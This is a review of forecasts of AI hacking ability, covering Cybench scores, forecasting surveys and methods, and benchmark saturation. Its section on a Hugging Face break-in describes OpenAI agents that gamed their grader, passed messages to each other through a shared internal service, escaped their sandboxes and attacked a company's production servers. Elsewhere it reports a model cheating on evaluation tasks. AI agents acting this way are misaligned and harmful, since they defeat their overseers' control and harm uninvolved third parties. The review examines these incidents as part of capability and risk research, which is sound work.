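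Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several published tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

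Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. The main support from real software is Anthropic's own finding that Mythos Preview often turned flaws into exploits that could run any code, which earlier models rarely managed. But a benchmark that describes the flaw is a fair test of the ability to exploit known flaws, since a real attacker would also know about the flaw beforehand. The seven months are therefore good evidence of a real advance, but not of success against a defended company.

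Epoch AI looked mostly at real software because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on every public benchmark that it knew of for finding flaws in source code. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

The rise is large, but Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model. Organisations that search much harder will find more flaws even if the tool is no better. To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching, someone would have to give an older model the same code and budget.

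Other evidence from real software was mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received free credits. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

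Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That is reasonable, but several tools had examined curl before Mythos Preview did, and together they may have left little to find, even if none was as good as the new model.

*HoF-Bench*, published the following month, adds some support for Epoch AI's view because small models did well on real flaws. But its researchers work at AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and that system had already found all 95 flaws, so they may be unusually easy for AI to find. The models also produced three or four reports for every known flaw they found, and someone would have to read them all.

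Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This could save a lot of work. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that early users still needed people to direct the models and check their results.

Newer benchmarks could provide a cleaner comparison. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether agents can predict inputs that expose flaws in real C and C++ programs. The best score is 55.0%, which leaves room for improvement. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers everything from finding a flaw to repairing it, but only for memory errors.

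Chris Meserole, who heads an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, told the US Congress in June that there had been no sudden jump. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists previously unknown flaws that AI systems had found since 2024, and a forecast of a programming benchmark that proved roughly right. The list need not contradict the figure of seven months, which is about exploiting flaws rather than finding them. It shows that AI could find flaws before Mythos Preview, but not how fast AI was improving.

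As the review illustrates, the most realistic evidence about AI and hacking tends to be the hardest to interpret. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the same problem. A benchmark can hold the task and the budget fixed, while a count of real vulnerabilities depends on both the model's skill and how hard people looked for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could all fetch software through a shared internal service called Artifactory.

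OpenAI's technical report traces much of the trouble to tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models has ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in Artifactory. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

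OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the independent evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the grader would read their records and reject flags obtained this way, so they wanted to learn how the grader worked and hoped to find clues on Hugging Face.

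The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then combined login details that Hugging Face users had left in public view with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

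The two reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand the grader. The outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They warn that it made mistakes and that they may not have caught them all.

### Was it foreseeable?

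Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, argues that the agents' ability should not have surprised anyone, because expert assessments and several benchmarks had already shown that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. It says the details would have been hard to predict.

Some benchmarks are better evidence than others of what models can do to real systems. The attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, whereas ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the agent information about the flaw. FrontierCyber is better evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol found new flaws in real products while attempting it. Models had linked many steps into a full takeover on the UK's simulated networks, but the AI Security Institute had warned that its early results did not establish whether models could do this to well-defended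 targets.

No benchmark had tested hundreds of agents working together, either. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the public had no benchmark scores for it.

Seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Meserole told Congress that leading models could find new vulnerabilities and posed a credible risk to important infrastructure. Epoch AI wrote in its June review that wide access to Mythos-level skills would probably lead to more successful attacks unless companies repaired flaws much faster. So Epoch AI is right that people could have predicted the general ability. But neither warning included a probability that anyone could now score, and people arguing after the event can easily pick the evidence that fits.

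Predicting that a model can attack a company is also different from predicting that it will. In simplified form,

P(attack) = P(able) × P(tries, if able)

A hacking benchmark helps measure only the first factor, because the agent is told to attack. The second can change greatly while the model's ability stays the same. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In early experiments, using the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's public products reduced this tendency, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold.

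The best warnings about how the models would behave came from inside OpenAI. During training in May, agents had already left each other messages in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. Knowing about these events would have given someone much better grounds to expect trouble than knowing only the models' scores.

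Running many agents also makes it likely that at least one will do something rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, independently of the others. With 30,000 agents, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The real agents weren't independent, which made things worse because an agent that found a way in could tell the rest.

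An agent may also attack a real system because it has been misinformed. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes three incidents, reported by Anthropic, in which models working on CTF tasks gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told the environment was an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet.

### Do scores overstate or understate real ability?

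One argument that benchmark scores overstate real ability is that they fall when tests become more realistic. Mythos Preview scores nearly perfectly on Cybench, but it completed only 29.2% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, which simulates whole attacks. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, completed 36.7%. Most simulations also lack an active security team, and adding one would presumably lower these figures further.

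The argument that benchmarks understate what models can do rests mainly on what agents have done outside the tests. A version of ARTEMIS built largely on a model with a mediocre Cybench score outperformed nine professionals, and OpenAI's agents broke into a company they had no instructions to attack. In both cases many agents shared the work, whereas a benchmark normally scores one agent at a time and gives no credit for useful discoveries other than the expected answer.

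Which case is stronger depends largely on how many attempts an attacker gets. An attacker who had a 36.7% chance each time and could keep trying would almost certainly get in eventually, but only if the company learned nothing from the failures. If its staff notice the first attempt and close the gap, the attacker's chance may be lower than 36.7%. Hardly any benchmark measures how likely staff are to do this.

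## How accurate have forecasts of cyber benchmark scores been?

Between late 2024 and April 2025, three groups forecast Cybench scores for about the end of 2025. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected 62%, a statistical model gave 66%, and a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario projected 80%. The survey's organisers recorded an outcome of 82%. All three forecasts were too low, but they were for different quantities, and the 82% isn't an exact measure of any of them.

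### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 345 answered the Cybench question. Most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so general scepticism about AI can't explain why they underestimated Cybench scores.

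The survey covered five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Skill | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
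| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

RE-Bench sets a score of 1 to match a strong solution by a human expert, so its scores aren't percentages. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best reported scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

The forecast for Cybench was the furthest off. Epoch AI calls it the one exception among generally good forecasts, but Epoch wrote that before revising its reported OSWorld score upward. With the revised score, the median forecast for OSWorld was also more than 12 points too low.

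The last column comes from respondents who chose to give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For Cybench, 91 of 130 ranges (70%) contained the actual score of 82%, so most of these respondents considered that score possible. That share is only slightly below 80%, but it is a weak test of their calibration because all 130 ranges were judged against the same outcome.

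#### Why were the forecasts too low?

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Epoch AI thinks two mistakes were common. Some respondents stressed how hard Cybench was without extrapolating from how much its scores had already risen, and many expected companies not to publicize high scores.

The argument about secrecy had a weakness even at the time, because the question was about the best score from any company and only one company had to publish. Anthropic was willing to do so. Its safety policy set no level of hacking skill that would require stronger safeguards, so a high score had no automatic consequences. Other companies did publish less. For example, o3 still had no public Cybench score in May 2025.

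The starting score was also out of date. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the organisers gave respondents the 35% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Not every respondent would have predicted the same rise from the higher score, but the outdated figure probably lowered the median forecast by at least a few points.

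By May there were signs that scores would rise quickly. On OpenAI's own set of professional CTF tasks, o1 had scored 23%, o3 had scored 58%, and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent for online research, had scored 70%.

Some respondents did much better than the median on Cybench. The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and did particularly well on Cybench. But their worst results were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected faster progress than occurred. Their success on Cybench may therefore reflect a general expectation of fast progress rather than special insight into hacking. Across all respondents, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy on the five benchmarks between those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it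 later.

### Where did the 82% come from?

The outcome comes from the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The model's average success rate was 0.82 with one attempt per task. Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks because of problems with infrastructure and time.

Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reads the result as 32 correct out of 39, which is 82%, although an average over several runs needn't correspond to a whole number of tasks. The missing task makes little difference, since the score on all 40 would have been 80% if the model always failed it and 82.5% if it always succeeded.

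The number of attempts matters more. Manifold's prediction market on the same question, *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, reproduces the survey's rules. The rules allowed up to ten attempts per task, because human teams can usually submit more than one answer. They also required the AI to cost no more than the human labour it replaced, and let the organisers adjust or reject scores that contamination had substantially raised.

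Anthropic's single-attempt figure was therefore stricter than the question required. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, solved 60% of the tasks with one attempt and, according to Anthropic, 76.5% with ten. The extra attempts removed about two fifths of its failures. If ten attempts had reduced Opus 4.5's failures by the same proportion, its score would have been just under 90%, and the median forecast would have been about 27 points too low instead of 20.

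The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists Opus 4.5 at 89% with one attempt on a subset of 35 tasks, 7 points higher than its earlier score of 82% on 39 tasks. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic dropped tasks that the model usually failed, since 82% of 39 is about 32 solved tasks and 89% of 35 is about 31.

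Independent tests often give lower scores. Princeton HAL, a leaderboard based on its own tests of many models, shows 20% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the survey listed at 35%. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, 5 points below Anthropic's figure. A forecaster predicting an independent tester's result with an ordinary scaffold could have been right to choose a number well below 82%.

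The timing of one release also made a large difference to how accurate the forecasts looked. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in January 2026 instead of November 2025, and no other company had done better, Sonnet 4.5 would have held the record, with 76.5% in ten attempts or 60% in one. The median forecast would have looked almost perfect compared with the 60% score.

Cheating is another uncertainty, since nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of Opus 4.5's solves were clean.

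### A forecast from release dates and chat ratings

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a statistical forecast of Cybench scores in February 2025. Few leading models had a Cybench score, so instead of fitting a curve to past scores, the researchers first predicted models' general capability and then used that to predict their Cybench scores.

They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model's rating rises when people prefer its answer, and rises more when the other model has a high rating.

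The first step assumes that the best models' ratings rise in a straight line over time:

z = ax + b

where x is the release date and z is the Elo rating. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a and b using only models that had a higher rating than any released before them.

The second step turns the rating into a benchmark score:

y = σ(cz + d), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here y is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly when its value is near 0 or 1 and faster in between. They fitted c and d using all the models because they expected the relationship between rating and score to be the same for weak and strong models.

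With this curve, each extra Elo point multiplies the odds of success, y / (1 − y), by the same factor. Suppose a model rated 1,280 scores 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and every 50 Elo points triple the odds. A model rated 1,330 would then have odds of 3 to 4 and score 43%. At 1,380 the score would be 69%, and at 1,430 it would be 87%. Equal steps in rating therefore raise the score by different amounts, in this case 23, 26 and then 18 percentage points.

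Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-shaped curve that depends only on release date. Using Elo as an intermediate step lets the forecast use more data, because many models without a Cybench score have an Elo rating, and models that never led the field can still help fit the second equation.

#### How well did the method work on old data?

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the method, which means they used older results to predict newer ones that were already known. They sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions into four groups by release date. They fitted the equations to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They measured the error only for the leading models.

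Forecasts that used release dates to predict Elo, and then Elo to predict benchmark scores, had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. This is a root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points. Replacing Elo with a general ability score calculated from other benchmarks reduced the error from 9.5 to 8.2 points, but leading models often lacked the necessary results. Using training compute instead of release dates to predict Elo raised the error to 19.7 points.

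The 9.5-point error is a poor guide to the likely error in the Cybench forecast. None of the six benchmarks requires a model to work as an agent, and some of the test periods covered only two months, whereas the Cybench forecast was for almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

#### The two Cybench forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for low elicitation and another for high elicitation. For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran models on Cybench with a simple scaffold that had a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. None of the 16 models with a score exceeded 20%. The forecast for January 2026 was 55%, so it relied on a part of the curve where they had no data.

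The high-elicitation forecast also included the best results on public leaderboards, which raised the predicted Cybench score to 66%. The same change raised the SWE-bench Verified forecast from 54% to 87%. The increase was much smaller for Cybench, probably because few people had yet worked hard on getting high scores on it.

The high-elicitation forecast, which is the one comparable to Anthropic's 82%, was 16 points too low. The low-elicitation forecast may have been about right, since GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 45.9% with the simple CyAgent scaffold in Lin and colleagues' test. This comparison is rough because the scaffold was different and better models came out before January.

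Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved mainly through larger training runs, and companies had just begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Chat ratings may also have missed some of the improvement. In their data, GPT-4o mini and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same chat rating, 1,274 and 1,268, but scored 8% and 27% on SWE-bench Verified. Chance can't explain a gap that large on 500 tasks. If companies improved their models' work as agents faster than their chat answers, forecasts based on chat ratings would be too low.

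The statistical model and the survey gave very similar forecasts. They predicted 87% and 88% for SWE-bench Verified, which were too high, and 66% and 62% for Cybench, which were too low. The model's Cybench forecast was too low even though it did not account for companies hiding their results, so respondents' expectation of secrecy probably explains only part of their error. Cybench scores also rose faster than expected from earlier trends.

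Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when a model would reach 90% on Cybench. Their best guess was December 2026 with high elicitation, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029, and June 2027 with the simple scaffold. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks it was tested on. Solving one of the other five would have brought it to 90% of the full benchmark, so leading models very probably reached 90% around the start of the interval.

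They may have done so even earlier. The notes on the Mythos Preview system card also list Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at 100% with one attempt. But AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) says Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 attempts to get close to 100%.

### The AI 2027 projection

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, set out the cybersecurity assumptions behind it. Dean extended past Cybench scores along an S-shaped curve and arrived at these figures:

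| | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Leading Chinese company | 35% | 50% | 90% |

Dean then converted the scores into the length of hacking job an AI could do, so an error in the Cybench forecast would affect later parts of the scenario too.

The figures are for each company's best internal model, which may be months ahead of anything it has released. The model gets up to ten attempts at each task and is told after each one whether it was right. Running it must also cost no more than paying people to do the same work. This condition probably mattered little, since running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench cost $12.90 in total on Princeton HAL's leaderboard, while some tasks had taken expert teams many hours.

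The projection for December 2025 was 80%, close to the 82% that Opus 4.5, a public model, scored with one attempt. Ten attempts would have raised that score, and the leading company may have had a better private model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, so an early version may already have existed in December. The figure Dean was forecasting could therefore have been anywhere from the low 80s to 100%.

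The forecast's starting point was probably also too low. Dean estimated that the best internal US model scored 40% in December 2024, but the US government's institute had measured o1, which OpenAI released that month, at 45%.

Dean's figure of 100% for December 2026 was also cautious. Mythos Preview solved every task in Anthropic's subset eight months before that date, with one attempt at each. The subset omits five tasks, so this isn't strictly 100% on Cybench, but it is hard to argue that progress on hacking puzzles was slower than the scenario assumed.

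Most of the scenario's other numbers were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. It also says that AI had become very good at helping people hack, but that its ability to hack alone was less clear. Cybench scores were ahead of the scenario while the project was still unsure whether AI could do the kind of work Cybench is meant to test.

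### Which forecast was best?

Taking 82% as the truth for all three forecasts gives a simple ranking, with Dean first, Pimpale and colleagues second and the survey last. The conditions were quite different, however:

| | AI Digest survey | Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | November 2024 to January 2025 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Forecast | 62% | 66% | 80% |
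| Which models? | Any with a published score | Any with a published score | Best internal model of the leading US company |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Not fixed | Up to 10, with feedback |
| Cost limit | Human labour | None | Human labour |
| Distance below 82% | 20 points | 16 points | 2 points |

Part of the ranking still holds under the fairer condition of ten attempts. The best public model would almost certainly have scored at least 82%, so the survey's median was at least 20 points too low. Dean's forecast was at most 20 points too low, because no model can score above 100%. Dean's forecast was therefore at least as close as the survey's median, whatever the unpublished scores were.

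It is less certain whether Dean or Pimpale and colleagues were more accurate. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast missed by 16 points. Dean's forecast was closer only if the leading company's best internal model would have scored below 96% with ten attempts, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it would have.

Dean also had an easier task, forecasting about eight months ahead in April 2025, while the survey's first respondents had to forecast 13 months ahead. A single benchmark result is too little evidence to show that one method is generally better. If Cybench scores had risen as slowly as SWE-bench Verified scores did, the most cautious of the three forecasts might have been the most accurate.

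### Forecasting platforms and later surveys

Forecasters on Metaculus answered the same question as the survey's respondents and came closer. Their median in December 2024 was 70.3%, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 59% and 80%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* (2024). However, only eight people made forecasts. The question's page later showed an estimate of 82.6%, but the forecasters may have already seen Anthropic's result by then.

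Metaculus forecasts were also higher than the survey's on other questions. In February 2025, the Metaculus medians were 70.8% for OSWorld, 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, and an 85% chance that OpenAI would report a medium level of cybersecurity risk. The higher forecasts were more accurate on OSWorld, Cybench and the risk question, and slightly less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. There were too few people and questions to tell whether Metaculus forecasters were more skilled or just expected faster progress in a year when progress was mostly fast.

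A second version of the Manifold market, in which traders could win real money, gives even weaker evidence. When it closed in February 2025, it showed a 62% chance of a score of 75% or more, so its median fell in the range that contained the outcome. However, the market had only seven traders, and it gave the correct range a 20% chance, barely more than the 17% it would have had if all six ranges were equally likely.

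The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The questions are about the whole year, so there is no final result yet.

Expert panels have also made forecasts for the end of 2026, though the one closest to hacking is about software tasks. It uses the time horizon, defined here as the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, and 3 hours among the public.

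The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its results, so early and late respondents had different information about the best existing model. The same thing happened when OpenAI announced o3 during the 2025 survey. A median of both groups is hard to score fairly, because some of its error may come from old data rather than poor judgement.

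Other forecasters have tried to predict attacks directly. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters estimated the chance of such an attack on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. This is much closer to what governments worry about than a Cybench score. But to settle the question, someone has to establish that a state carried out the attack, that AI enabled it and that the disruption was significant. A state can make its role very difficult to prove, so even a forecast that was right about the attack could be scored as wrong.

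## What happens when models reach the top of a benchmark?

Cybench went from very hard to almost useless for comparing leading models in about 18 months. The table shows the rise in average success rate with one attempt per task.

| Published | Model | Score | Tasks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 40 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 37 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 39 |
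| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 37 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 35 |

The first score comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Anthropic. Scores from other testers rose differently. The top score on Princeton HAL's leaderboard was 25%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025.

Anthropic declared Cybench saturated in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 averaged 93% and solved all 37 tasks at least once in 30 attempts. *Section 3*, the notes on the later Mythos Preview system card, lists the same model at 100% with one attempt, but on 35 tasks. If Opus 4.6 had always failed two of the 37 tasks, it would have averaged 98% on the other 35, so the choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. On all 40 tasks, it would have scored between 86% and 94%, depending on how it did on the three left out of the 37.

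Scores on a benchmark can also reach a ceiling well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the flaw too vaguely for a model to tell which flaw to trigger, so it treats 95% as the maximum. It suspects the real maximum is lower still, because leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of tasks, but the instructions don't make clear that only a crash from the described flaw counts. The record of 85.6% may therefore be close to the best possible score, and a forecast of 97% would have been wrong no matter how good the models became.

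### What the ceiling hides

Suppose one model has a 97% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and another has a 99.9% chance. The weaker model fails 30 times as often, but it has about a 30% chance of a perfect score on a single run through the benchmark. If both models get 40 out of 40, their scores don't show the difference in reliability.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied at 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks but differed clearly on ExploitBench. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was the first of its models to make any progress toward controlling memory inside the barrier around Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that only Mythos Preview escaped the barrier. In summer 2026 the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 100%.

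The ceiling also hides differences between forecasters. If, in early 2025, one forecaster expected the best model of late 2026 to barely solve the hardest Cybench puzzle and another expected it to break into well-defended companies on its own, both should have predicted 100%, and both would have an error of zero. A third forecaster who expected slower progress and predicted 95% would be only 5 points off. Statisticians call such a 100% score censored, because it gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

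Asking forecasters when a model will reach a given score avoids part of this problem. Forecasters who all predict 100% by the end of 2026 may still disagree about the month in which a model first reaches 90%, and the actual month can show who was closer. But these dates don't help judge forecasts of progress after models reach the top score.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, by Constantin (2026), quotes the Stanford AI Index's warning that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Researchers can make harder puzzles, but a forecast of the new benchmark's score will run into the same problem once models saturate that benchmark too. They have therefore tried two kinds of measure with no built-in maximum.

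### Measuring the length of a task

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a model can complete, instead of the percentage of tasks it solves. METR mostly tests software work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR determines how long each of its 228 tasks takes a human. Typically, about four software engineers attempt each task against the clock. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate.

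METR then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

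For an invented model with α = 3 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives its chances on other tasks:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 27% |

Setting the left side to log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is only 9 minutes. Headlines about "one-hour tasks" and "nine-minute tasks" could therefore describe the same model using different success rates.

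A time horizon can keep growing after a percentage score would have reached 100, and a forecast of two hours is clearly different from a forecast of two months. But multiplying the time horizon by the same amount doesn't always take the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their data doesn't show whether hacking tasks have a similar range of almost equal difficulty.

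### The trend in cyber time horizons

Three groups of results apply this method to hacking:

| Source | Success level | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | 6 minutes for the best models | About 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | About 3 hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.7 months since 2024 |

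Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks and gave each model one attempt per task. Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizons in the table aren't directly comparable because the tasks, success levels and computing budgets differ. The doubling times are closer together, but the methods are similar and could share the same errors.

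AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of short cyber exercises. For the rest it used experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. It estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth leads to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The faster rate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single result gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

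Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and solved the longest tasks in AISI's suite. The longest takes a human about 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth when AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

Locating the horizon on the curve requires tasks that the model fails. If a model solves everything up to 12 hours, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. AISI keeps the token limit partly because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon at all.

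Changing the token budget can shift a model's time horizon more than several months of progress would. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. Part of the increase may have come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. A forecast of a cyber time horizon therefore needs to specify the token budget, the number of attempts and the success level.

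#### Two forecasts for Mythos Preview

Models have also reached the limit of what METR's software tasks can measure precisely. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR gives no precise estimates above that length, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview was the first model to pass the 16-hour mark.

Two forecasters had predicted very different horizons for this model, both starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared models' general capability scores with their METR horizons and predicted 16 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated to 87 hours. METR's result was above 16 hours, which is consistent with the 87-hour forecast and only weak evidence against the 16-hour one. METR's measure was supposed to avoid the ceiling, but it could not distinguish between two forecasts that differed by a factor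 of five.

Donahue's method also shows the risk of converting one measure into another near the top of a benchmark. The line fitted to 14 earlier models had an R² of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. But none of those models had a horizon above about 12 hours, so the close fit is little evidence about whether the line stays straight beyond that.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of runs can also decide the result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours) when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out those runs didn't solve the problem either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

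### Combining benchmarks into an index

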